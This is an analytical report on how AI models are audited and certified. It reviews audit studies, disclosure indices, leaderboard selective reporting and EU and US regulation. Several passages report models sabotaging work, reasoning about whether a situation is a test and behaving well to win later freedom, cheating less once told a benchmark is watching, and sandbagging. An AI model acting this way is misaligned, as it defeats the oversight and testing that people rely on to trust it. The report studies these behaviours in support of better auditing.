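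In the first task, the auditor estimates how differently a model treats two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by up to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by at most 0.03. The difference in treatment is the gap between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone.

The second task is to catch a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues score the detectors by how often they rate a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector given only the model's final prediction scored 0.5 however many queries it made. Access to the model's internals raised the average score to roughly 0.7.

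In the third task, the auditor tries to detect lies by large language models. Detectors scored 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations and no access to the model's internals. They scored 0.92 with only 100 conversations plus the activations from one layer, the one closest to the output. With 3,000 conversations and the same layer, they scored 0.98. Adding deeper layers generally improved the score by almost nothing. A developer worried about its secrets might therefore offer an auditor access to that one layer instead of the whole model.

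But all those scores are for the kind of lie the researchers trained the detectors on. On other kinds, detectors with full access and the most data averaged 0.67, and on one kind they did no better than guessing for two of the models. A certifier couldn't conclude that a model was honest just because a detector like this had found no lies.

An auditor of a simple model may need only its outputs. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra could only query the models, but it found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. However, an auditor can systematically vary each of the stroke models' 25 inputs, which it can't do with a language model because that accepts any text.

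### False alarms and buried evidence

A certifier has to know how often an auditor reports problems in sound models. AuditBench provides little evidence on this because every model in it has a planted behaviour. Liu and Yang included eight models without planted flaws, and GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of these. A certifier that refused every model for which the auditor listed a problem would therefore certify almost no applicants.

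Most of those reports described real effects. Across all the models, 60 per cent of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed the check they had set in advance, usually because the effect was too small to count. For 15 per cent, they couldn't find the reported effect in the model at all. When the auditor found the planted flaw, it nearly always listed it first. An AI auditor like this is useful for proposing problems, as long as someone checks each one against the model.

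Anthropic has also tested the audits it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model.

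The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. One of the two it missed had written in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". The agent had flagged such conversations individually, but the evidence got lost among thousands of others, many showing milder misbehaviour. A certifier that received only the summary would have passed two saboteurs, so it should ask for the conversations themselves and for time to read the worst of them.

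### Models that recognise tests

The same saboteur's reasoning also included the question of whether the situation was "real or a test", and the idea that good behaviour in a test might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. It behaved well in that conversation.

Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. For *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), researchers showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked which were which. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89 on the same scale as before, where 0.5 is guessing. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as well as American models in a few months.

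Recognising a test sometimes seems to change what a model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick and admittedly tentative experiment, added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. An auditor who made the purpose of a test that obvious could form a much better impression of Fable 5.2 than its users would.

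OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite effect, with all six models studied doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. This may also explain the Fable result, since the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured. A test score can be a poor guide to what a model does in real use, and the certifier can't assume that the error favours the applicant.

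Models can also deliberately underperform in tests. Sheshadri and colleagues note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that black-box access was not enough to identify the models that did so.

Models' ability to recognise tests is one of the better arguments for giving auditors deeper access. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 used interpretability tools to judge when the model's awareness of a test had shaped a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43 per cent of audit conversations, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Nobody could have measured this from outputs alone. But cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An auditor with white-box access might be able to find out by altering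 the model's internal signs of test awareness. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers did this and the model's safety-related behaviour changed.

Internal documents can also help by making the tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor the instructions, tool descriptions and code that a model works with in real use. Their measure of how well the test conversations passed for real ones rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, though the new tests were still far from convincing. The model's rate of cheating didn't change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the earlier, less realistic tests.

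### Planted flaws, small samples and willing developers

Almost all the detection rates above come from flaws that researchers planted, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the auditor was right. Planted flaws may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant a flaw changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a fault that developed during ordinary training might be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones. Liu and Yang told their auditor which three kinds of problem to look for, a hint that real auditors don't get. Anthropic's saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did.

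The samples are also small, especially when people do the auditing. The sandbagging game had ten models and a single team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate. In Anthropic's test, the auditor made no mistakes on two benign models and caught all three saboteurs. By the clean-record calculation, these results rule out only a false-alarm rate above about 78 per cent and a miss rate above about 63 per cent. AuditBench's figures are more precise because AI auditors can repeat a test hundreds of times, but AI auditors may fail in different ways from people.

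The most serious limitation for certification is that the people who built these models wanted the audit to work. Anthropic's human auditor, Sam Bowman, does a similar job on the company's real models. He could trust the conversations, and nobody was trying to waste his two hours. Only the second task in Goyal and colleagues' study involved a cheating developer, and even there the activations came from the real model. Goyal and colleagues expect several layers of activations to be harder to fake than a single answer, but catching a good fake would take a capable detector and many samples.

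None of these experiments tested what happens when a developer removes incriminating files from its training data before handing the data over, or gives the auditor a safer model than the one it sells. In the second case, even white-box access would not help the auditor certify the model being sold.

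## Studies of what developers disclose

Most outsiders see only what the developer chooses to publish, which is much less than these auditors see. Several research teams have read the published documents and counted what is missing.

### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how each had built, tested and released its flagship model. A company got a point for each item it disclosed in enough detail. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed 89 per cent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then dispute their scores or add information, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

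The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one.

Companies disclosed least about their training data. Eight of the 13 gave no information on its size, languages or subject matter, and the average score for that group of questions was 15 per cent. The average scores were 26 per cent for computing power and 25 per cent for how people use the models. Companies were most open about things their customers need anyway, and all 13 published terms of use and a log of changes to the model.

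The answers about testing matter most to a certifier. Twelve companies published results on what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, and three published evidence on how well their safeguards work. None adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorized answers. Wan and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that companies publish more about capabilities because those results help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue.

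The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, partly because the scoring became stricter. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and 55 were new. The mix of companies also changed. In 2024, all 14 companies had volunteered and filled in their own reports. In 2025, only seven of the 23 companies approached did so, and the researchers compiled reports for another six from public documents.

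Some of the decline is real, though. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Amazon, Anthropic and Google faced the same new questions and each lost two to six points, so the questions alone probably don't explain Meta's drop. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

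The total is a poor measure of safety because each question counts for one point, so disclosing the water used in training counts as much as disclosing a risk test before release. IBM also has less to protect than its rivals. It put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and the companies whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about how much they used. Scores also partly reflect effort, since companies that wrote their own reports and argued with the researchers did considerably better. The frontier models in this edition, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, are long out of date.

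### What agent developers publish

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, studied products instead of companies. They looked for 45 facts about each of 30 prominent AI agents, using public information up to the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 facts concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, making 240 entries across the 30 agents. They found no information for 135 of those entries.

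For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests. Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for 23 agents and could document such testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety items.

Half of the agents came with a reference to a general safety framework, a document describing how a company plans to manage risks. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for frontier AI in 2025. But a certifier needs test results, and good ones are much harder for a company to produce than a written plan.

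Even a disclosed test may be of little use. HubSpot, which sells a tool for building business agents, said that the security firm PacketLabs had tried to break into its system, but published neither the methods nor the results.

The agent index also suggests that applicants may not know everything about their own systems. Most of the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. HubSpot's customers, for example, configure their own agents on HubSpot's platform, which uses a model from OpenAI. The customers can't inspect the model, and HubSpot doesn't know in advance every way they will use it. A customer applying for a certificate might not know how the model had been trained or tested. The certifier would then need information from OpenAI, which would not be the applicant and might have no duty to provide it.

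Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" when they had confirmed that something doesn't exist. Some of the 25 agents without published results may still have gone through thorough private testing. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

### Summaries of AI medical devices

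Most companies in the indexes faced no examiner, but in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI medical devices. It clears most of them after the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The public then gets a summary, which the manufacturer normally writes.

Eric Wu and colleagues, in *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), read the summaries of 130 devices. For 126 of them, the only studies reported were retrospective, meaning the manufacturer had tested the device on data that already existed. The summaries of 93 devices didn't report testing at more than one site, and 59 didn't give the number of patients.

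Later reviews covered more devices and found similar results. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) read summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6 per cent of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, about 18 per cent gave their ages, and 46 per cent gave detailed performance results. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored about 1,000 summaries on a 17-point scale, and the average was 3.3. The FDA's 2021 guidance on good practice had improved the average by less than one point.

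These reviews measure the gap between what the certifier knows and what the public knows. The FDA sees a much longer file than the public summary, so it may well know the patients' ages, and a sparse summary isn't evidence that its examination was poor. But a children's hospital often can't tell from the summary whether a cleared device works on children. This would be one of the easier gaps to close, because the FDA could require manufacturers to publish a few standard facts that many of them have already submitted.

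### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of the results. The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool favours one group of applicants with the rate for the group it favours most.

Lucas Wright and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to look for the summaries on the websites of 391 employers. In *Null Compliance* (2024) they report that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. That sounds like mass lawbreaking, but Wright and colleagues couldn't tell. The law covers a tool only if it largely replaces human judgment, and the employer decides whether its own tool meets that description. An employer that decides it doesn't can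 stay silent without explaining why. So a missing report might come from an employer with no such tool, one with a tool it considers exempt, or one that is breaking the law. (This is the same problem as in the disclosure models, where a developer with a bad result can hide among those that never ran the test.)

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and the vendors of hiring tools. The vendor typically holds the tool's scores, while the employer may hold job applicants' demographic details, and neither has much reason to volunteer them. New York City's rules let more audits go ahead by allowing auditors to pool data from several employers, or to use test data when there isn't enough real data. But an impact ratio from pooled data could hide a bad result at one employer.

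Counts of non-compliance also depend on who does the checking. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The city's department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Twenty-seven private tests at Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective disclosure in AI testing concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. The leaderboard measures popularity, not safety, but a high ranking is valuable advertising.

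Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers entered several unreleased versions of a model on a leaderboard under anonymous labels. The developers could see the scores privately and then release the version that did best. Using comparisons collected between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 such versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for image tasks.

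Estimates of how much testing multiple versions raises a developer's score differ widely. Singh and colleagues' paper gives two conflicting figures for its simulation: a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects that gain to disappear as new votes come in.

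Singh and colleagues also tested this in practice by entering two identical copies of one model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a developer can exploit that noise if it can pick the higher score. If each score has a margin of error of about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 21 points too high on average. Scores can vary more when the versions differ. Singh and colleagues entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 38 points apart.

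LMArena's better argument is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so the effect of a lucky early score fades. A certifier that relies on a single test report doesn't have that protection. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that ranking models by score favours lucky ones as well as good ones, even without private testing, when each model takes the test only once.

Several of the lead researchers, including Singh, work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They accused LMArena of favoring a few large companies under an unstated policy. LMArena says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any developer can test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

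Neither side disputes that developers could keep scores private, and they still can. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) published that May, developers can test several unreleased versions and receive the results in confidence. If a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score is marked "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes, so a developer can avoid the label by testing ten at a time. The software developer Simon Willison had complained that LMArena skipped the most interesting point in its first replies, that companies could leave the lower scores unpublished.

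Meta's selective reporting apparently went beyond the leaderboard. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

### Forms that make gaps visible

Readers of Meta's published score could not see that 26 others were missing. Structured disclosure is meant to fix this by requiring developers to report set items in a fixed form, so that omissions show up as blanks and readers can compare companies' answers. Tomei and colleagues argue that insurers, auditors, buyers and investors all need this kind of standardised information before they can price AI risk.

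A useful form would ask about the things a certifier finds hardest to see.

| Field | What the answer could expose |
| --- | --- |
| Main sources of training data, and what the developer filtered out | Whether a model that refuses to answer ever learned the answer |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | Good scores that come from memory |
| Exact version tested, and how it differs from the one on sale | Tests on a safer model than customers get |
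| Number of versions and runs, with every score | Discarded failures |
| Time, staff, tools and computing power spent on each test | Half-hearted testing |
| Outside testers, their access and their right to publish | Reviews that the developer controlled |
| Changes since the test | Results that no longer apply |

The transparency index includes some of these fields, such as data sources, overlap, outside testers and changes. But none of its 100 questions covers how many times a developer ran a test or how hard it tried to draw out a dangerous ability. A developer could therefore score full marks on the index even if it submitted only the best of ten runs.

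When a developer leaves an item blank, the form should make it choose between "we did not test this", "we tested it but won't publish the result" and "this doesn't apply to our model", because these mean very different things to a certifier. Wan and colleagues do something similar when a supplier holds a fact that the company lacks, such as the energy used by a rented data centre. They give the company the point if it says so and names the supplier.

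Some evidence suggests that companies disclose more when asked to fill in a fixed form. When the index's researchers first asked companies to do this in 2024, they each made new information public on an average of 16.6 items. Several disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used. An earlier study cited by Wan and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they met a commitment to protect their models from theft. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index described such measures, some because the index's researchers had asked.

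These companies took part voluntarily, though, and became less willing over time. Among those that declined in 2025, one said its team was too busy and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. A voluntary form mostly shows which companies are willing to answer.

Since August 2025, the European Union has required any company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the European Commission. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The first part of the template identifies the company and the model, and gives the rough size of the training data. In the second part, which covers data sources, the company must name the large public datasets it used, say whether it licensed any data or used its customers' data, and describe any data it generated with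 other AI models. For text collected from the web, it must name its crawlers and list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies. The third part covers how the company respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The list of domains is the most valuable part, because outsiders can check it against what a model's answers suggest it was trained on, and website owners can check it against their own server records. Other parts are too vague to help a certifier much. The company only has to report the amount of text by picking one of three bands, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The form also doesn't require the company to say whether it removed legal but dangerous material, such as papers on making a virus more infectious. This makes sense for a form designed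 largely with copyright holders in mind, but a safety certifier would need a different one.

Early adopters included Hugging Face, which completed the form for its small model SmolLM3, and the Swiss universities behind the open model Apertus. Both projects already described their training data openly, so they are weak evidence of how a reluctant company would complete the form. Wan and colleagues name copyright lawsuits as one reason for secrecy about training data, and a company being sued will presumably disclose as little as the template allows. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice scored slightly higher on the 2025 index, but mostly for openness about matters such as usage policies rather than data.

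### Registering a test before running it

A blank for "number of runs" helps only if the developer fills it in honestly. Medicine partly addresses this problem by requiring researchers to register a trial before they know the result. They record the treatment, the number of patients and the main outcome they will measure. If the results are never published, or the published paper features a different outcome, anyone can notice.

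In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues published a comparison of the FDA's files with the medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. Drug companies had to tell the FDA about every trial they meant to use in support of an application, so its files included the failures as well as the successes. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and the companies published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished, published 11 in a way that made them look successful, and published three as failures. A doctor who read every published paper would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51 per cent positive. The published papers also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did.

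The FDA, as certifier, had the full list, so only the doctors and patients who relied on its approval were misled. LMArena is in much the same position with Chatbot Arena, because every private version is tested on its system and it knows all the scores. Singh and colleagues want it to publish every score and to cap the number of versions a company can test at once, perhaps at three. LMArena argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, which benefits everyone. It could keep that benefit and still publish each released model's score together with the number of versions tested.

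Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments, published before and after registration became normal and all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only two (8 per cent) did. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on another outcome related to heart disease, which some researchers might have presented as the main result without registration.

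Registration probably caused some of the drop from 57 to 8 per cent, but we can't tell how much from this study, because it compares two periods and nobody assigned trials to register or not. Ordinary care for heart patients also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to do better. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two other explanations, since they found no change in how often trials used a placebo and no link between industry co-funding and positive results.

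Registration also needs enforcement. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under US law and found that 41 per cent had reported on time and 64 per cent had reported at all. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their original plans. The papers had left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so, even though the plans were public. Reporting seems to have improved for antidepressants. Turner and colleagues returned to the subject in 2022 with 30 trials of four newer drugs, and found that companies had openly published seven of the 15 that failed or had doubtful results.

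For an AI safety test, the developer would register the model version, the test, the number of runs, the effort it would put in and the passing score. The register would have to keep the test questions secret, or the developer could train the model on them. Developers run so many tests while building a model that registering all of them would overwhelm the certifier with paperwork, so it makes sense to register only the tests that support the application.

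Registration would be much easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug trial needs hospitals, patients and an ethics committee, so it's difficult to run one in secret. A developer can privately run many AI tests in an afternoon on its own computers, so it could wait until it found a version that passed before registering the test. Registration would therefore work best when the certifier runs the test itself or draws questions that the developer hasn't seen. On its own, it would catch careless or half-honest selection, which may be the most common kind, but a developer determined to cheat could get round it.

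### When the answer is there but false

All these counts rely on documents taken at face value. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and Wan and colleagues scored what companies said about themselves. A false statement would normally earn the same credit as a true one on either index.

PIP would have scored well on a count of disclosed items, since its file accurately described the approved gel, even though many of its implants contained a different one. So would a developer that carried out forty test runs but listed only ten. A complete and honest file can also mislead if the model detected the tests and behaved differently during them. Once a certifier rewards complete forms, developers have a reason to fill them in whether or not they have the facts.

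A fixed form makes some lies easier to catch. IBM split its $10 million into $4 million for data processing and $2 million for each of three other stages, so a reader can at least check that the parts add up. An auditor can compare a stated number of runs with the company's computing records, and a former employee can say that the number is wrong.

In a free-form report, a dishonest developer can leave out a failed test without writing anything false. If the form requires results from every run, the developer has to enter a false number under its own name. That is riskier where the law punishes false statements, as California's SB 53 does for some statements by frontier developers about catastrophic risk.

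## What laws and agreements require applicants to hand over

Giving a false number in a disclosure form is risky only if somebody can punish the applicant for it. AI laws and agreements differ widely in who can do that and in what applicants must hand over. An EU notified body can sometimes inspect a model's parameters, while an auditor that a developer hires under the White House accord of September 2026 sees only what the developer agrees to show.

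| Text | What the developer supplies | Who receives it | When | Maximum penalty for false or missing information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems that need a notified body | Technical documentation, data sets and, as a last resort, the model | Notified body | Before sale | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading answers |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, further information and access to the model | The European Commission's AI Office | On request | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
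| California SB 53 | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | The public and the state | Incidents within 15 days | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | The public and the state | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus an annual audit report | The public and the state, with redactions | Incidents within 72 hours, audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
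| White House accord | Whatever the developer and its auditor agree | The auditor and the company's board | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | None |

For large companies, the EU limit is whichever amount is higher, and turnover means worldwide annual turnover.

### Which systems need an outside examiner in the EU

The AI Act lists eight areas in which a system can count as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. In seven of them, the company assesses itself. It checks its own quality system and documentation, signs a declaration, and keeps the file in case a national authority asks for it.

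Among stand-alone AI systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an outside examiner, called a notified body. A company that fully applies the EU's official technical standards can choose to assess its biometric system itself, so fewer of these systems will need a notified body as those standards are completed. AI that forms part of a product with its own safety rules, such as a medical device or a lift, follows that product's existing procedure, and the usual examiner also checks the AI requirements.

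Under EU law, a company can also conclude that its system isn't high-risk, even in a listed area, if the system only does something minor such as a narrow clerical task. New York City's hiring law leaves employers a similar choice, but the EU version is somewhat better because the company must write down its reasons and show them to a national authority on request.

Where a notified body is involved, Annex VII of the Act gives it full access to the training, validation and test data where this is relevant and necessary for its work, remotely if need be. It can demand more evidence or tests, and it must run its own tests if the company's don't satisfy it. It can see the trained model and its parameters only after every other reasonable check has proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request.

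Putting training data ahead of parameters is defensible. The data can show whether a model that refuses a question ever learned the answer, and in AuditBench the tools that examined models' internals often added little. But the last condition favours applicants with orderly records. TÜV Rheinland saw orderly records at PIP for a decade and would have had trouble explaining why they weren't enough.

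The fine for misleading a notified body applies to misleading answers to the body's requests. False information in the original application would presumably come under the Act's general fine for breaching a provider's duties, which is up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover.

The Act originally applied these rules to the listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, mainly because the technical standards were late. Under either timetable, notified bodies have had almost no chance to use these powers on AI.

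### The AI Office and general-purpose models

Frontier models mostly fall under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. Nobody certifies these models, but their developers must keep technical documentation and publish the training-content summary described earlier. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

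Article 91 lets the Commission demand this documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office can request access through an interface or by other means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

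These are the strongest powers in any of the texts, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It could fine a developer with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million for refusing access or giving misleading answers. SB 53 caps the penalty for one false statement at $1 million.

Under the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk and to include the evaluators' reports in what they send to the AI Office. The Act itself doesn't require an outside evaluator for these models. A signatory can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether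 the risk is acceptable.

The second exception could matter a lot while there are few qualified evaluators, and the company itself runs the search for them. Signing the Code is also optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but it can propose how.

### Three American state laws

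California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American law on frontier models. New York and Illinois copied most of it. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), all three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put their heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws concern "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

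A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can publish this summary on the day of release, so a certifier that relied on it would have no time to act before the release.

The incident reporting rules are narrow. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists four kinds of incident. The first three require actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model or loses control of it. The fourth occurs when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly not count.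 A developer that discovers a qualifying incident has 72 hours to report it in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California. If someone is in imminent danger, the deadline is 24 hours in all three states.

Illinois added the audit. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside party every year to check whether it has complied. The auditor needs demonstrated competence, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor but can't tie the payment to the result. (The Gujarat trial suggests that this isn't much protection when the developer also does the choosing.)

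The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including full versions of everything the developer published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may forbid copying or note-taking. Security can justify such limits, but they would make it hard to compare a stated number of test runs with computing records, which is slow work. A ban on notes would also make it hard to write the detailed report required of the auditor.

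The audit's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. The auditor checks whether the developer published the required documents and followed its own framework, and how good its internal controls are. If a framework promises an afternoon of bioweapons tests before each release, the auditor can confirm that the tests were run, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether an afternoon was enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has much the same weakness.

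The state sees less than the auditor. The developer keeps the full audit report, publishes a redacted copy and sends that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If they ask to see the report, the Act gives them only the redacted version. The developer may remove trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify its redactions. Nothing in the Act allows it to remove a finding for being unfavourable, but the only outsider who can check whether it has done so is the auditor, who may be bound to secrecy. Brundage and colleagues wanted regulators to get the full text in at least some cases.

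All three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The Illinois ban isn't limited to statements made to particular people, so it seems to cover lying to the auditor about whether the company followed its framework. It's less clear that it covers staying silent about a failed test. Each law leaves the fines to the state attorney general.

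A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category and a negligible share for the biggest. Congress set the same maximum after the 737 MAX crashes. Repeated violations in New York and Illinois carry fines of up to $3 million each, which is still little. Damage to a company's reputation and evidence for later lawsuits probably deter more than the fines do.

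### Rules for auditors nobody has to hire

California's SB 53 left out the annual outside audits that its predecessor, SB 1047, would have required, according to the American law firm ZwillGen. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. California has since passed legislation on auditors, but it does not require anyone to use them.

Weil counted California's SB 813, a bill on independent verification organisations (IVOs), as a failure in July 2026, but it came back in a weaker form and Newsom signed it on 9 September. According to a committee analysis from earlier in the year, the bill would then have created a state commission on AI standards. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead gives the job to an existing agency, which has until January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an IVO.

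No developer has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). The law doesn't give an IVO any right to see a developer's data, models or staff, so access depends on the contract. An IVO must report to the state every year on its methods, funding and governance, but doesn't have to report what it found. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers a much weaker incentive to be audited than the protection from lawsuits in Fathom's proposal, which is probably appropriate while nobody knows how good the audits are.

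A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) carries the official digest. Registered auditors can't have interests that would impair their independence, and the public can report misconduct. The final bill is also weaker than an earlier version, which barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars this only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for a frontier developer afterwards still has a reason to be lenient.

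The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bills, though MLex (2026) reports that both companies would prefer Congress to set the standards.

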